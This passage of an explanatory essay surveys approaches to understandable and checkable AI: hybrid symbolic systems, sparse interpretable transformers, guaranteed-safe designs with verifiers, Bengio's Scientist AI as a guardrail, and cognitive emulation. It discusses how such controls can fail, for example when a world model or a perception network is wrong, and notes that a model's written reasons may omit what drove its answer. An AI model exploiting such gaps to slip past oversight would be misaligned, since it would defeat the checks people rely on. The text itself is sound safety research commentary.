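Marcus also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and its output was seventeen instead of seven. He predicted that systems without explicit models of the world would keep making such errors. Later language models solve such problems easily, so the better argument for explicit reasoning now is that people can check it.

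In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, described in early 2025, a language model suggests a point or line to add to a diagram, and a program with hand-written rules derives what follows. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The system solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. In July 2025, however, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported gold-medal scores at the Olympiad from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Hard problems can therefore be solved without such a program, but people had to grade those proofs line by line.

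In 2026 Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that moves blocks under the rules of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, a system that planned with explicit rules and used learned movements succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best network that went directly from pictures and instructions to movements. With four blocks, which neither had been trained on, the system with explicit rules succeeded 78% of the time and the network never did.

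Both hybrids worked on problems with complete rules. Marcus also wants explicit models for open-ended situations, such as a news story or an emergency on a spacecraft. Somebody or something has to supply the knowledge for those models, and people spent decades writing it by hand without producing enough.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to understand. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This discourages superposition, because a unit with few connections can't easily take part in many patterns at once.

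To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could without hurting its performance on that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.

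Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and reading it let the researchers predict a failure. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. If the model writes two closing brackets only when the average exceeds 0.1, it will get long lists wrong. When the researchers tested the whole model on long lists, it failed, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few interpretability results connect reading a network to predicting its behavior this directly.

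*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a first test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became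 much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark.

### Confining the opaque part

Other designs leave the network opaque and limit what it can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs that each have three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

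Imagine a warehouse cart whose speed an opaque network chooses. The specification is that the cart must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. The world model says that the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second, so that

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × 2)

If a person stands 1.5 metres ahead, the verifier allows 2 metres per second, because the cart would stop within 1 metre. It rejects 3 metres per second, because the cart would need 2.25 metres to stop. This check doesn't require anyone to know why the network proposed the higher speed. But if oil on the floor halves the braking force, a cart moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop and hits the person, even though the proof contains no mistake.

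An adequate model of how a conversation affects someone is harder to write than a braking formula. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach, but the hardest part is still largely a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes learned world models that a verifier can analyse, but presents them as a vision. It does cite methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original.

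Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to make AI safer by giving it no goals of its own and few means of acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his design, *Scientist AI*, which would propose theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it. The design restricts what the system does, but its estimates would still come from large networks, and nobody has an exact specification of "harm" to check them against.

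The company Conjecture proposed *cognitive emulation* in 2023. Its founders wanted systems that reason in steps people can follow and that minimize "magic", their term for computation nobody understands. Users could then predict what a system cannot do, much as they can with a human colleague. The proposal included no experiment, and the roadmap Conjecture published in December 2024 was also a plan. If a language model carries out the steps, its written reasons may leave out what determined the answer.

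### Where do the symbols come from?

Every design with an explicit reasoner faces the same objection, which is that the reasoner's symbols usually have to come from a learned network that interprets pictures or sentences. The proof about the cart assumes the person is 1.5 metres away. If a network misjudged that distance and she is really 0.8 metres away, the verifier will approve a speed at which the cart hits her.

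Defenders can reply that a small opaque component is easier to check than a wholly opaque system, especially if its output has to satisfy known rules. Suppose a network reads the colours of the 54 stickers on a Rubik's Cube from photographs, and an ordinary program works out the moves. If the network gets each sticker right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it misreads at least one sticker on

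1 − 0.995⁵⁴ ≈ 24%

of cubes. But a cube has exactly nine stickers of each colour. A single mistake always leaves ten of one colour and eight of another, so the program can notice and take new photographs. Only about 3% of cubes have two or more misread stickers, and the count catches many of those as well. If one large network went straight from photographs to moves, there would be nothing to count until the cube came out wrong.

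The reply depends on being able to check the network's output without using the same skill as the network. This is also possible for the cart if a laser measures the distance. There is no such check for a bird's species, because anyone checking the label must already be able to recognise the bird. Named features help only as far as someone has time to inspect them.

With language, the opaque part may be large. A program can easily apply the rule that a tenant needs written consent to sublet, but deciding whether an email that says "fine by me, as long as they're quiet" counts as consent takes most of what people mean by understanding English. Even in mathematics, people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language by hand for Google DeepMind's hybrid systems.

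*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests having AI systems turn part of what they have learned into code that a verifier can check. It illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket. She can usually write that method as a program, but she can't do the same for the way she recognises her mother.
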